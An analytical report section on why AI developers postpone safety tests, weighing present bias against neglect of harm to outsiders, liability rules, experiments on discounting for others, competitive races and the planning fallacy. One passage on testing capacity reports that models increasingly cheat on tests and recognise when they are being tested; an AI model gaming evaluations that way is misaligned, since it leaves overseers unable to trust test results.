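Economists call the harm that a decision does to other people an externality, such as the pollution from a car. An internality is a loss that people impose on themselves by choosing badly. *Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy* (Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky, 2012) traces that term to work from 1993. Present bias is a theory about internalities. The earlier examples of developers putting off tests left out externalities, because they treated all the later damage as the developer's own.

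### A formula first used for generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968) applied the quasi-hyperbolic weights to successive generations in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) point out that β is naturally below 1 in this model if parents care less about their children than about themselves.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1. Parents would like their children to give up 70 so that the grandchildren can have 100, because they value the sacrifice at 42 and the gift at 60. When the children come to decide, their own 70 counts in full and the gift still counts as 60, so they refuse. The parents and the children disagree because each generation puts itself first, not because anyone has changed their mind.

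In the original model, a low β means limited generosity. Laibson applied the same weights to a single person, so in his model a low β means a lack of self-control. An economist who finds a β of 0.6 in a set of choices therefore still has to work out which of the two explains it, and for an AI developer it could easily be both.

### Two developers that refuse the same test

Suppose a test costs c now and prevents harm of H in the next period, and that δ is 1. The developer counts a share s of that harm as its own, because it cares about the victims, expects lawsuits or fears for its reputation. On the day of the test, the prevented harm is worth β × s × H to the developer, so it tests only if

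c < β × s × H.

One period earlier, the cost and the harm both lie in the future and β cancels out, so the developer plans to test if c < s × H. The table compares two developers facing a test that costs 40 and would prevent harm of 100.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.6 | 1 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value of the prevented harm, one period earlier (s × H) | 50 | 30 |
| Plan for a test costing 40 | Test | Don't test |
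| Value of the prevented harm, on the day (β × s × H) | 30 | 30 |
| Decision on the day | Don't test | Don't test |

A and B behave identically on the day, although only A has a present bias. Both would run any test that cost less than 30 and refuse any that cost more, as would a developer with a β of 0.75 and an s of 0.4. Decisions made on the day depend only on the product of β and s, so even a long record of them would not be enough to tell A from B. A and B differed in what they planned. The reports of OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o and o3 describe what the company did when the time came, and on that evidence it could be either A or B.

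The fourth premise holds only if s is in a certain range. With A's β of 0.6, a developer would run the test if s were above 0.67. If s were between 0.4 and 0.67, it would plan the test and then not run it. Below 0.4 it would never plan the test, so its present bias would make no difference. Present bias can therefore be the reason a test does not happen even if more than half of the harm falls on others, but not if nearly all of it does. The range is narrow for a developer with a milder bias, such as the β of 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues found for effort, where it is only 0.40 to 0.45.

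A mild bias can do more damage if the developer can put the test off repeatedly. In the earlier example, the test cost 10, each week of delay caused damage of 3, and a developer with a β of 0.89 that decided once a week tested immediately. If it counts only 30% of the damage, a week's delay adds 0.9 instead of 3. It then puts the cost of waiting at 0.89 × 10.9 = 9.7, which is less than 10, so a naive developer waits, and does the same every week. An unbiased developer with the same s would compare 10 with 10.9 and test immediately, provided it expected to sell the model for more than about 11 weeks. Neither the bias nor the neglect of other people would delay the test alone, but together they delay it endlessly. After ten weeks, outsiders have suffered damage of 21 and the developer 9.

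The value of s probably varies a good deal between dangers. If a developer's chatbot gives customers harmful advice, they can sue or leave. If a model helps someone plan an attack, investigators may never learn that it was involved. Developers are therefore more likely to plan tests for harms that people can trace back to them. Present bias could lead them to postpone these tests rather than tests for other harms, which they may not want to run in the first place.

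All these calculations use the same β for harm to others as for the developer's own losses. People may be more or less impatient when choosing for others than for themselves, and experiments have studied this.

### When curing the bias is not enough

If the test costs 60 instead of 40, A does not want to run it even when planning ahead, because preventing the harm is worth only 50 to A. Curing A's present bias would not change that decision. Society would still gain 40 from the test, since it would prevent harm of 100 at a cost of 60.

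If the harm is 100, A runs tests that cost less than 30. It plans tests that cost between 30 and 50 but then refuses to run them. It never plans tests that cost between 50 and 100, although society would gain from them. With a β of 0.89, A would run every test that cost less than 44.5, and its bias would stop only those between 44.5 and 50. It would still rule out those between 50 and 100 because it disregards the harm to others. Unless executives are much more biased than the people in most experiments, external harm is the larger problem for a developer like this.

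Who loses also depends on the cause. Suppose again that the test costs 40, and that each developer bears the share of the harm it counts. By not testing, A saves 40 but suffers 50, so it loses 10, while outsiders lose 50. B saves 40 and suffers 30, so it gains 10, while outsiders lose 70. Society loses 60 in both cases.

If the delay harmed only A, anyone who wanted to prevent it would have to explain why A's earlier plan deserves more respect than its later decision. O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the plan when they describe immediate gratification as something people's "long-run selves" do not appreciate. The objection that this is paternalistic has little force when half the harm falls on strangers, because the delay harms them whichever of A's preferences is the real one.

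A and B also seem to deserve different kinds of blame. A meant to run the test and failed to, whereas B got what it wanted at other people's expense. If B had announced the test to please its critics, it would also have deceived them. But A's weakness is a poor excuse. Häggström (2025) remarks in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, when discussing the incentives of AI companies, that an explanation for a behaviour is not automatically an excuse for it.

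Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver and all three passengers. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a stronger duty of restraint when deciding whether to release GPT-5, partly because Altman had asked hardly any of the people the model might endanger. Häggström concedes that no large project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, and suggests democratic consent instead. The public has not agreed to a developer's delay in evaluating safety, whatever the reason for it, whereas a person who skips the dentist has at least agreed to the risk.

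A and B differ most clearly in the remedies they would accept. Strotz showed in 1956 that people whose preferences change over time will want to restrict their own future choices. A is in this position. When it plans the test, it expects a gain of 50 − 40 = 10, which it discounts to 6. If it foresees that it will postpone the test, it should pay up to 6 for an arrangement that forces it to go ahead. B would lose 10 under the same arrangement, so it would accept only if someone paid it at least 10. Advice to AI developers to bind themselves in advance assumes that they resemble A.

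### Making developers count more of the harm

Liability, taxes and rules can raise s, so they can influence both developers. B would run the test that costs 40 if its s rose above 0.4. A would need an s above 0.67, because it still discounts what it expects to pay later.

The timing of a penalty therefore matters. A charge of slightly more than 10, payable on the day of release, would persuade either developer to test before releasing. If the same charge were payable only after a long lawsuit, it would still persuade B, but A would need a charge of at least 16.7. Most liability for AI accidents would come late, so it is a weaker remedy for a present-biased company.

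Stricter liability can still leave a biased developer better off. If the law raised s to 0.7 for both developers, both would test. A would gain 10, because it would pay 40 for the test instead of suffering harm of 50. B would lose 10, because it would pay 40 instead of suffering harm of 30.

Allcott and colleagues found the same effect in energy policy. They assumed that some car buyers pay too little attention to the future price of fuel. A tax on energy then reduces pollution and steers these buyers towards cars that suit them better. In their simulation of the American car market, a tax equal to the estimated climate damage made consumers better off by $6.90 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented, not counting the benefit to the climate. This result depends on how much buyers undervalue fuel costs, which Allcott and colleagues took as given.

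They also found that one tax cannot correct both problems well. A tax high enough to make inattentive people buy efficient cars will also make them drive too little, because fuel will cost them more than the harm it does. Taxing energy to correct for pollution and subsidising efficient cars to correct for inattention works better. Developers pose a similar problem. To make A run every test that benefits society, a court would have to charge it 1/0.6, or 1.67, times the harm it caused. An unbiased developer facing the same charge would spend up to 167 to prevent harm of 100. Ordinary liability combined with a fixed date for the test would avoid this waste.

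Customers can be present-biased too, and one who uses an AI system carelessly to save time may harm a third party. In most economic models, the law can deal with this by making the user pay. Friehe, Rößler and Dong (2020), in *Liability for Third-Party Harm When Harm-Inflicting Consumers Are Present Biased*, found a case for making the manufacturer bear some of the loss when users are present-biased. A developer might therefore deserve a higher s because its customers are present-biased, even if it is not.

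Liability cannot raise s without limit. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that a company with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on making it safe.

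A negligence rule can make up for some of this. Suppose a developer has assets of 500 and its model could cause harm of 1,000. A test costs 40 and reduces the chance of that harm from 10% to 5%, so it is worth 50 to society. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever its model causes harm. The test then saves it only 5% of 500, or 25, so it does not test. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, which here means testing. Without the test it expects to pay 10% of 500, or 50, and with the test it pays nothing, so it tests. Even with present bias of β = 0.89, avoiding that payment is worth 44.5, more than the test's cost of 40. But with assets of only 300, the developer would not test under either rule.

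Ordinary accidents would not bring the largest developers close to this limit. Now that it is listed on the stock market, Anthropic could pay for most such accidents, though not for the kind of catastrophe it warned investors about. Small companies would reach the limit much sooner.

Shavell discusses several remedies, each with a drawback. The state can require companies to insure themselves against the full harm, but an insured company no longer has any reason to take care if its insurer cannot see how careful it is. An insurer could easily check whether an evaluation took place, but not how hard the testers tried. The state can also require companies to have a minimum level of assets. This would exclude some companies that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case, a drawback that Shavell (2005) also raises. Direct safety rules, which some American states now have for AI, do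 not depend on a company's wealth, but they are only as good as the regulator's understanding of the danger.

Developers may also disagree about how large the danger is. Even a developer with no present bias that counted all of the harm as its own would refuse the test costing 40 if it thought the harm was 30 instead of 100. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes on AI's external harm fall short because a regulator cannot observe these beliefs. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then use the trial's results to decide whether the public gets the system. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they found that compulsory testing alone was not enough, but that combining it with liability came close to the best outcome for society if tests were cheap, even for companies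 that could not pay for all the harm. Compulsory testing also works whether a developer's problem is a low β, a low s or too much optimism.

### Later selves as other people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether a person's later self is so different from another person. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection through memories, intentions and character, and that this connection weakens over time. He imagined a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer decades later. The boy regards the old man he will become much as he would a stranger. Parfit concluded that great imprudence can be morally wrong, because people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

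If Parfit is right, β and s are more alike than they first appear. The formula's origin in a model of generations also suggests this. A would then have wronged someone even if all the harm fell on A itself. But the connections Parfit describes fade over years, while present bias appears within days or hours. An executive is almost the same person next week as today, so Parfit's argument gives no reason to neglect next week's burdens while still caring about those of the week after.

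A later self also has some power that strangers lack. An executive who skips a test this week can still run it next week, or can sign an agreement now that protects their later self. The people whom an untested model might harm can do neither unless the law gives them a way.

Parfit's comparison fits companies more literally than it fits people, because an executive who puts off a test today may have left by the time a scandal breaks. The harm then falls on the company, not on the executive who made the decision. The company as a whole might count half of the harm from an untested model, while the executive who sets the test date counts much less.

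### Tests that harm outsiders

An evaluation can itself harm other people, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

If a test costs 40, harms outsiders by 70 and prevents later harm of 100, running it leaves society 10 worse off, so postponing it until the developer can run it safely is the right decision. A developer that counted the same share of both harms would not run such a test, because it would bear the whole cost of 40 but count only part of the net reduction in harm of 30.

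A developer might, however, run a test that leaves society worse off if it expected accidents during testing to stay secret. Suppose a test costs 10, harms outsiders by 95 and prevents harm of 100, so that society loses 5 overall. A developer that counts half of the harm it prevents but only a tenth of the harm it causes weighs 10 + 9.5 = 19.5 against a benefit of 50, and runs the test. Even with a β of 0.6, it would value the benefit at 30 and still go ahead.

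Making developers pay for accidents during testing would correct this but make testing more expensive. Some would then test less unless they also had to pay for harm from models they released without testing. A negligence rule that covered both kinds of harm would avoid this problem. A developer could then escape liability by testing in a secure environment, and would have reason to postpone a test only until that environment was ready.

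## Experiments on delay when others bear the cost

Several experiments have tested whether people are as present-biased about other people's burdens as about their own. In some, people choose for a stranger and have nothing at stake themselves. In others, they choose between their own interests and a stranger's. A developer deciding whether to test a model also has its own interests at stake.

### Scheduling a stranger's work

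Kölle and Wenner (2023), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, studied both kinds of choice with the same people. They brought 240 participants to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. Participants turned eight-letter words into numbers, using a code that changed after every word, and each word took a little over half a minute. Everyone who attended all three sessions and finished their work received €40 at the end, regardless of how they had scheduled the work.

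As in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates, first a week ahead and again when the second week arrived. They did this both for themselves and for another participant, who would have to do the work.

Participants planned an average of 23.9 tasks for themselves in the second week but chose only 22.7 when it came. The number they chose for the other person fell from 23.4 to 23.1, a change small enough to be chance. Kölle and Wenner estimated a β of about 0.91 for people's own work, close to the 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues had found, and about 0.97 for another person's work, which they could not distinguish from 1. Carelessness does not seem to explain the difference, because when each postponed task added fewer tasks to the third week, people postponed more work almost as reliably for others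 as for themselves.

An earlier brain-imaging study, *What Is for Me Is Not for You* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2011), suggested that other people's rewards are less tempting than one's own. An immediate reward activated areas of the brain that respond to rewards only when it was for the participant rather than someone else. Participants also chose more patiently for the other person. But Kölle and Wenner note that the study found no overall difference in present bias, which is distinct from patience.

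Not every study has found that people are more patient on others' behalf. De Oliveira and Jacobson (2021), in *(Im)patience by proxy*, asked 220 people to divide up to an hour or more of copying dull text between that day and a session six weeks later. Participants who knew nothing about the other person's patience gave others 2.1 minutes less work that day than they gave themselves, and 2.8 minutes less when the other person was a stranger. When participants first saw how patient the other person claimed to be, the gap disappeared for friends. For strangers it stayed at about 2.5 minutes but was not statistically significant.

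De Oliveira and Jacobson conclude that people meant well but underestimated how patient others were. They did not design the experiment to measure present bias, and participants made all their choices on one day, so nobody had a chance to abandon a plan. *Other People's Money*, by Vlaev and colleagues, also reports that people were less patient when making choices for others, in this case about money, especially when they were less certain about those choices.

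In the experiments on work, the same stranger does both the early and the late work, so the choice is more like a manager scheduling a safety team's hours than a company weighing its own costs against the public's safety. A regulator that sets a test date differs from both, because it weighs a burden on the company against harm to other people. Still, Kölle and Wenner's result is mildly encouraging for rules that let someone outside the company set the date. An outsider might choose a later date than the testers would, as de Oliveira and Jacobson's participants did, but would be less tempted to postpone the test when that date arrived.

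### One's own work against a stranger's

Even with the β of 0.97 for other people's work, a developer could still postpone a test that protects strangers, because it pays for the test itself. Suppose a test costs 50 and later prevents harm of 100, which the developer counts at half, and that its β is 0.91 for its own costs and 0.97 for harm to others. A period ahead, the cost counts as 45.5 and the prevented harm as 48.5, so the developer plans the test. On the day, the cost counts as 50 and the prevented harm still counts as 48.5, so it backs out. The bias about its own costs is enough to reverse the plan, provided that this bias is as strong in decisions that also affect strangers.

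Kölle and Wenner tested this by having participants divide tasks between themselves and another person. Their model assumes that people have the same biases in these decisions as when they choose for one person at a time. A participant planning a week ahead would then give their own future task a weight of 0.91 and the other person's a weight of 0.97. Both weights would rise to 1 when the tasks became due, so the participant's own work would weigh about 7% more, relative to the other person's, than it did in the plan. People would therefore be more generous when planning than when the tasks were due.

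To separate this effect from other reasons people change their minds, Kölle and Wenner varied when each person had to work. The table shows how many tasks the participants took on themselves.

| When the participant works | When the other person works | Tasks taken on, decided in week 1 | Tasks taken on, decided in week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Week 2 | 16.2 | 15.1 | −6.7% |
| Week 3 | Week 3 | 15.6 | 15.0 | −4.1% |
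| Week 2 | Week 3 | 15.6 | 15.1 | −3.4% |
| Week 3 | Week 2 | 15.3 | 15.1 | −1.4% |

Participants became more selfish when everyone's work was due immediately. But they also seemed to become somewhat more selfish when all the work was still a week away. The two increases differed by less than half a task, which could easily be chance.

The third row of the table is the closest to a release decision, because the participant works now to spare someone else later. If present bias about one's own work mattered here, the number of tasks should have fallen further than in the second row, but it fell slightly less. One other comparison did point towards present bias, because people's generosity fell more when both people's work became immediate than when only the other person's did. When Kölle and Wenner combined all four arrangements, they estimated a β of about 0.97 for people's own work and 1.01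 for the other person's, and could not distinguish either from 1. Their margins of error make a β of 0.91 for one's own work unlikely in these decisions, though 0.95 is quite possible.

The experiment may have understated present bias, because each choice had less than a 1% chance of taking effect. Reddinger's experiment suggested that such uncertainty can hide much of the bias. However, participants showed a clear bias when they chose only for themselves, even though the same uncertainty applied.

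Participants also varied widely around these averages. When the work was immediate, about 56% became more selfish and 42% became more generous. A person's bias about their own work when choosing only for themselves hardly predicted their bias when a stranger's work was also at stake (the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance). This evidence suggests that an executive's habit of leaving their own reports until the last minute would not reliably predict whether they would put off a test that protects the public.

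Kölle and Wenner suggest that people may pay less attention to timing when they also have to think about who does the work. Their results exclude 58 participants who gave all the work to the other person at every exchange rate in at least one of the two weeks. These participants' choices don't show how they weigh their own work against a stranger's over time.

### Promising to give later

Experiments on donations show that people become less generous as the moment of payment approaches. In *Give more tomorrow*, Breman (2011) asked monthly charity donors to increase their donations. They agreed to larger increases when these started in a month or two rather than immediately, and the effect lasted.

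Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, found the same pattern with a single gift. When asked to give $5 from that day's payment, 31% of people agreed, compared with 45% when the $5 would come out of the next week's payment. Present bias alone can explain this only if the satisfaction of giving and the cost come at different times. If they came at the same time, moving the gift to next week would multiply both by β, and people would make the same choice as before.

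Their explanation is that donors start to enjoy looking generous as soon as they promise to give. The same thing could happen at a developer with no present bias. Suppose a test costs 40, the developer values the harm it prevents at 30, and each public sign of responsible behaviour brings credit worth 8. If the developer has to commit itself a month ahead, it gets credit both when it announces the test and when it runs it, so the test is worth 46 and it agrees. If it can reconsider on the day, it already has the credit for the announcement, so running the test is worth only 38 and it drops the test.

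In a further experiment, 163 people decided twice whether to make the same $5 gift, once a week ahead and once on the day. They also chose whether the earlier decision would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being the one that counted. About 23% agreed in advance and then refused on the day, while 14% did the reverse. Someone who foresaw the temptation to back out and wanted to resist it would have chosen 90%, but about two-thirds of those who backed out had chosen 10%. They seem to have wanted the freedom to change their minds, as developer B would if it announced a test to please its critics. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia concede that naive present bias, combined with a slight liking for flexibility, could explain some of these choices.

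The researchers also varied what participants learned about one another. In one version, others in the room heard both what each person had promised and how firmly they had committed to it. This raised the share who promised by about 15 percentage points, but giving on the day did not rise. In another version, others heard only about the promise. The share who promised stayed about the same, and giving on the day fell by nearly 14 percentage points. A developer that announces a safety test but runs it in private faces similar incentives. Of these experiments, the ones on donations best fit a case like xAI's safety framework, where the company made a public promise and then missed its own deadline.

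This early satisfaction seems to persist with larger sums. In *Intertemporal Altruism*, Chopra, Eisenhauer and colleagues (2021) offered participants up to €200 for themselves or up to €800 for a charity that treats tuberculosis, with delays of up to a year. When one payment came later than the other, participants discounted donations about as steeply as their own money. When both payments came on the same later date, participants were more willing to give up their own money the later that date was. Chopra and colleagues conclude that the satisfaction comes partly from the choice itself and partly from the later benefit to the patients.

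That would make approving a distant safety test attractive to executives, who could feel responsible today and pay for the test next year. The finding is not evidence of present bias, though, because Chopra and colleagues deliberately excluded immediate rewards. The earliest payments arrived three days after the choice.

### Paying now for benefits that others share

In the donation experiments, the donor's cost and the gift are often delayed together, but with a safety test the developer pays before release and the public benefits afterwards. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, studied such a gap between costs and benefits in a game where each player could keep some money or pay it into a common fund. Each contribution benefited the group by more than it cost, but returned less to the contributor than they had paid.

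When players gave up money the next day but the fund paid out a year later, contributions were about half those in a game where both happened the next day. When players gave up money a year later but the fund paid out the next day, contributions were about 70% higher than in that game. Delaying both by a year made no clear difference. Kölle and Lauer had to raise the fund's return by 92% to restore contributions when only the payout was delayed.

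This effect is strong, and the players, like a developer, faced an early private cost and a late shared benefit. But it shows impatience, or a low δ over a year, rather than a change of mind. Players also expected others to contribute less when the benefits came late, and were less willing to match what others gave. A developer that expects its rivals to skip their tests might react the same way without any present bias. Players also shared in the fund's benefits, whereas the victims of an untested model may have no connection with the company.

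In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for*, adolescents chose between an immediate reward for themselves and a later reward for themselves, a friend or a stranger. They took the immediate reward most often when the later one would go to a stranger, yet lengthening the delay affected those choices least. Strangers therefore lost out mainly because of who they were rather than because of the delay, which, in the terms used for developers, points to a low s more than to steep discounting. Part of the result may be unavoidable, however, because a reward that people already value little can lose little more value through delay.

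### From dull tasks to dangerous models

These experiments weaken but do not refute the fourth premise. Kölle and Wenner estimate that β for a person's own work rises from about 0.91 to about 0.97 when that work spares a stranger, so present bias is weaker in that case. If a developer had a β of 0.97 and counted half of a harm of 100, it would plan tests costing up to 50 and later refuse only those costing between 48.5 and 50, so present bias would seldom determine whether a test took place.

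It could still delay one. In the earlier example of a test that cost 10 and prevented damage of 3 a week, a developer that counted 30% of the damage put the test off every week if its β was 0.89. With a β of 0.97, it would count waiting a week as 0.97 × 10.9 = 10.6, which is more than 10, and test at once. But if it reconsidered every day, waiting until tomorrow would count as only 9.8, and a naive developer would keep postponing. The premise therefore holds best for a test that someone can easily put off for one more day.

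Kölle and Wenner found much clearer evidence of self-interest than of participants changing their minds. When both people's work was due at once and each task a participant took spared the other person one, about a third of participants took none of the 50 tasks. The rest took 36% of them on average. This behavior is closer to that of developer B, which counts too little of the harm from the start, than to that of developer A.

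None of these studies involved a company deciding whether to risk large, uncertain harm to many people. The stranger in Cologne faced at most about an hour of extra typing, and participants knew exactly how much work each choice would cause. An executive considering a safety test weighs lost sales and awkward conversations against a disaster that may never happen. Executives might stick to their plans more firmly than students do because the possible harm is so large, but they might also find that harm easier to disregard when the test is due because it is uncertain.

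Evidence about professionals does not fill this gap. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* compares professionals' choices for themselves and for others, but the choices concern risk, not delay. In a company, colleagues, bosses and shareholders may also strengthen or correct one person's bias. Applying the figure of 0.97 to an AI developer is therefore a guess, and the true value could be lower or there could be no bias at all.

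## Competition, limited capacity, optimistic planning and avoided information

The argument's fifth premise is that present bias fits the record better than any other explanation. The report has already discussed two alternatives, low concern for harm to outsiders and pressure from quarterly targets, and there are at least four more. A developer may hurry because of its competitors, lack the people and equipment to test on time, plan too optimistically, or prefer not to know what a test would find.

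Competition, limited capacity, optimistic planning or avoided information replaces present bias as the explanation for a delayed test if it would delay the test even at a developer with no present bias (β = 1). It combines with present bias if neither would delay the test alone.

### Competition

Suppose two developers each have a new model and must choose between testing it thoroughly and skipping the test to launch sooner. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them.

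| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 6 to each | 1 to the developer, 8 to the rival |
| Developer skips | 8 to the developer, 1 to the rival | 3 to each |

If the rival tests, the developer gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer gets 3 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both skip and get 3, although each would get 6 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is present-biased, and all the payoffs could arrive on the same day.

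Developers face this choice again with every new model, so each could agree to test as long as the other does. A developer that broke the agreement would get 8 once and then 3 each time, instead of 6 each time. Without present bias, a developer does better by keeping the agreement if δ from one model to the next is at least 0.4. With a β of 0.6, δ must be at least 0.53. Present bias therefore changes the decision only when δ is between 0.4 and 0.53, which would make developers very impatient even without present bias. A more likely obstacle is that neither developer can see how thoroughly the other has tested.

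Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is their enmity towards the winner. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

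A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but takes a greater risk if it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of m/(en), where n is the number of teams. If m/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The next table shows how likely a disaster is under their formulas when m is 1.

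| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in all these cases. More knowledge does too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. AI developers are probably closest to the last column, since they can try one another's released models. In that case, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety to stay ahead unless its lead is at least as large as its enmity.

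Teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. A developer in such a race could shorten or move its tests several times a year, each time because a rival had just done the same. To outsiders, this would look much like procrastination. But the model assumes a single race in which only winning matters. Real developers release several AI models a year and can survive coming second, so they have less reason to take extreme risks.

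*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model that is closer to an ordinary product launch. Each of two companies can launch an AI model immediately or test it for a period first. If only one launches immediately, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters, because it has gathered user data and its customers find switching inconvenient.

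For example, suppose a safe model earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 500 in liability, and 20% of models are unsafe. Launching without a test then has an expected value of 80 − 100 = −20 in the first period. Companies that launch together split both the earnings and the liability. For simplicity, assume the test always finds the fault, the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, and neither company discounts the second period. The result depends on how much of the market the first company keeps.

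| Share the first company keeps | Each, if both test first | Company that launches alone | Company that tests while its rival launches | Each, if both launch at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 32 | 30 | Both test |
| 70% | 40 | 36 | 24 | 30 | Both test or both launch |
| 80% | 40 | 44 | 16 | 30 | Both launch |

The last row is another prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, each company tests if it expects the other to test, and launches if it expects the other to launch. Choi and colleagues describe the case where both launch as a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

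A developer in the middle row can change its plans suddenly. It schedules a full test because it expects its rival to wait, then drops the test when it hears a rumour that the rival is about to launch. Its calendar would show a planned test abandoned just before it was due, as present bias predicts, even though the developer has a β of 1. The developer is responding to new information, but outsiders may never hear the rumour.

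Competition can sometimes delay launches. If tests are unreliable and two companies' models probably share the same faults, each company may wait to see how the other's launch goes. Choi and colleagues find that fewer companies may then launch at first than would be best for the two together. When tests are good, however, similarity between the models makes a race more likely, because a head start is valuable only if both models turn out to be safe.

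Executives at AI companies have also blamed competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did, but argued that limiting the pace of progress required companies to coordinate. A chief executive has an interest in blaming competition rather than his own company. Two months later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so competition did not prevent at least one leading developer from delaying a release.

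Competition is still a good explanation for tests that were short because a launch was near, such as some of those for o3. A developer that expects a close race would plan short tests from the start, and would shorten longer ones if the race turned out closer than expected. Competition explains xAI's late safety framework less well, because a few employees could have written it without delaying any model.

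### Waiting for the model and for testers

Putting off a test until the model is finished can also be sensible. Suppose again that a test costs 10 and each week's delay costs 3, this time because employees are already using the model. The developer expects to finish the model in a week, and there is a 50% chance that changes made before then would force it to repeat a test done now. Testing now therefore costs 10 plus half of another 10, or 15, while waiting costs 13. Even an unbiased developer would wait, and would test now only if the chance of having to repeat the test were below 30%.

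If training overruns by a week, the developer faces the same choice and waits again. Three overruns would lead to three postponements, each for a good reason. Uncertainty also gives a company reason to delay a launch. Grenadier and Wang treat this value of waiting as opposing present bias in decisions about when to invest.

The case for waiting is weaker if the model could do serious harm before its release. In the example, the developer would test at once if a week's delay cost 6 instead of 3, because waiting would then cost 16. Once the model is final, developers have no more changes to wait for, so this explanation cannot account for tests left until after release.

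A developer that is ready to test may still have to wait for testers. If one team needs three weeks per evaluation and a new model arrives every two weeks, the second test starts one week late and the sixth starts five weeks late. The developers in the queue have not postponed anything, so the delays would be just as long if they had no present bias (β = 1).

Tests are also becoming harder to build. According to Axios, many frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results do little to distinguish them. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote a new test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, added that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them, so testers also have to work out whether they can trust a result.

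A shortage of resources can delay the discovery of a danger even if every test takes place on schedule. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how quickly evaluators would notice new AI abilities, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. With a limited budget and current methods, the simulated evaluators often noticed them substantially late. Bova found that a statistical method METR had proposed reduced the problem. The simulated delays measure how long a danger goes unnoticed, not how far a test slips past its planned date.

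The main objection to this explanation is that the developers themselves control much of the capacity, since they decide how much access outsiders get and how much computing power safety teams have. Money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. A hundred unpublished software flaws at the highest price quoted to Axios would cost $10 million, which Anthropic took in about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Experienced testers are harder to hire at short notice.

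A shortage of testers, rather than present bias, can explain why one test was late, but present bias may explain the shortage. Hiring and training testers takes effort now, the benefit comes perhaps a year later, and no particular launch depends on it. A company could easily keep putting off this work and then find before each launch that it really does not have enough testers.

### Optimistic planning

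People often expect a job to take less time than it does, even when they know that most of their earlier jobs ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. For example, planners expected to finish the Sydney Opera House in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared when students expected to finish tasks with when they actually finished. Some students predicted when they would hand in a final-year thesis, and others when they would finish coursework or chores such as mending a bicycle. In a further study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish coursework.

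| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Coursework, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

The averages exclude tasks that students had not finished when the researchers last checked, so the true delays were longer. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Those dates were 48.6 days away on average, and fewer than half of the students met them. In the first coursework study, students were 74% sure of their predictions, about twice the share who turned out to be right.

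The students who thought aloud mostly described how the work would go. Only 3% of their remarks were about possible problems, and 7% were about how earlier work had gone. When asked about an earlier delay, students tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to happen again. In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience to the new prediction, and the bias disappeared. People who predicted when someone else would finish tended to guess too late.

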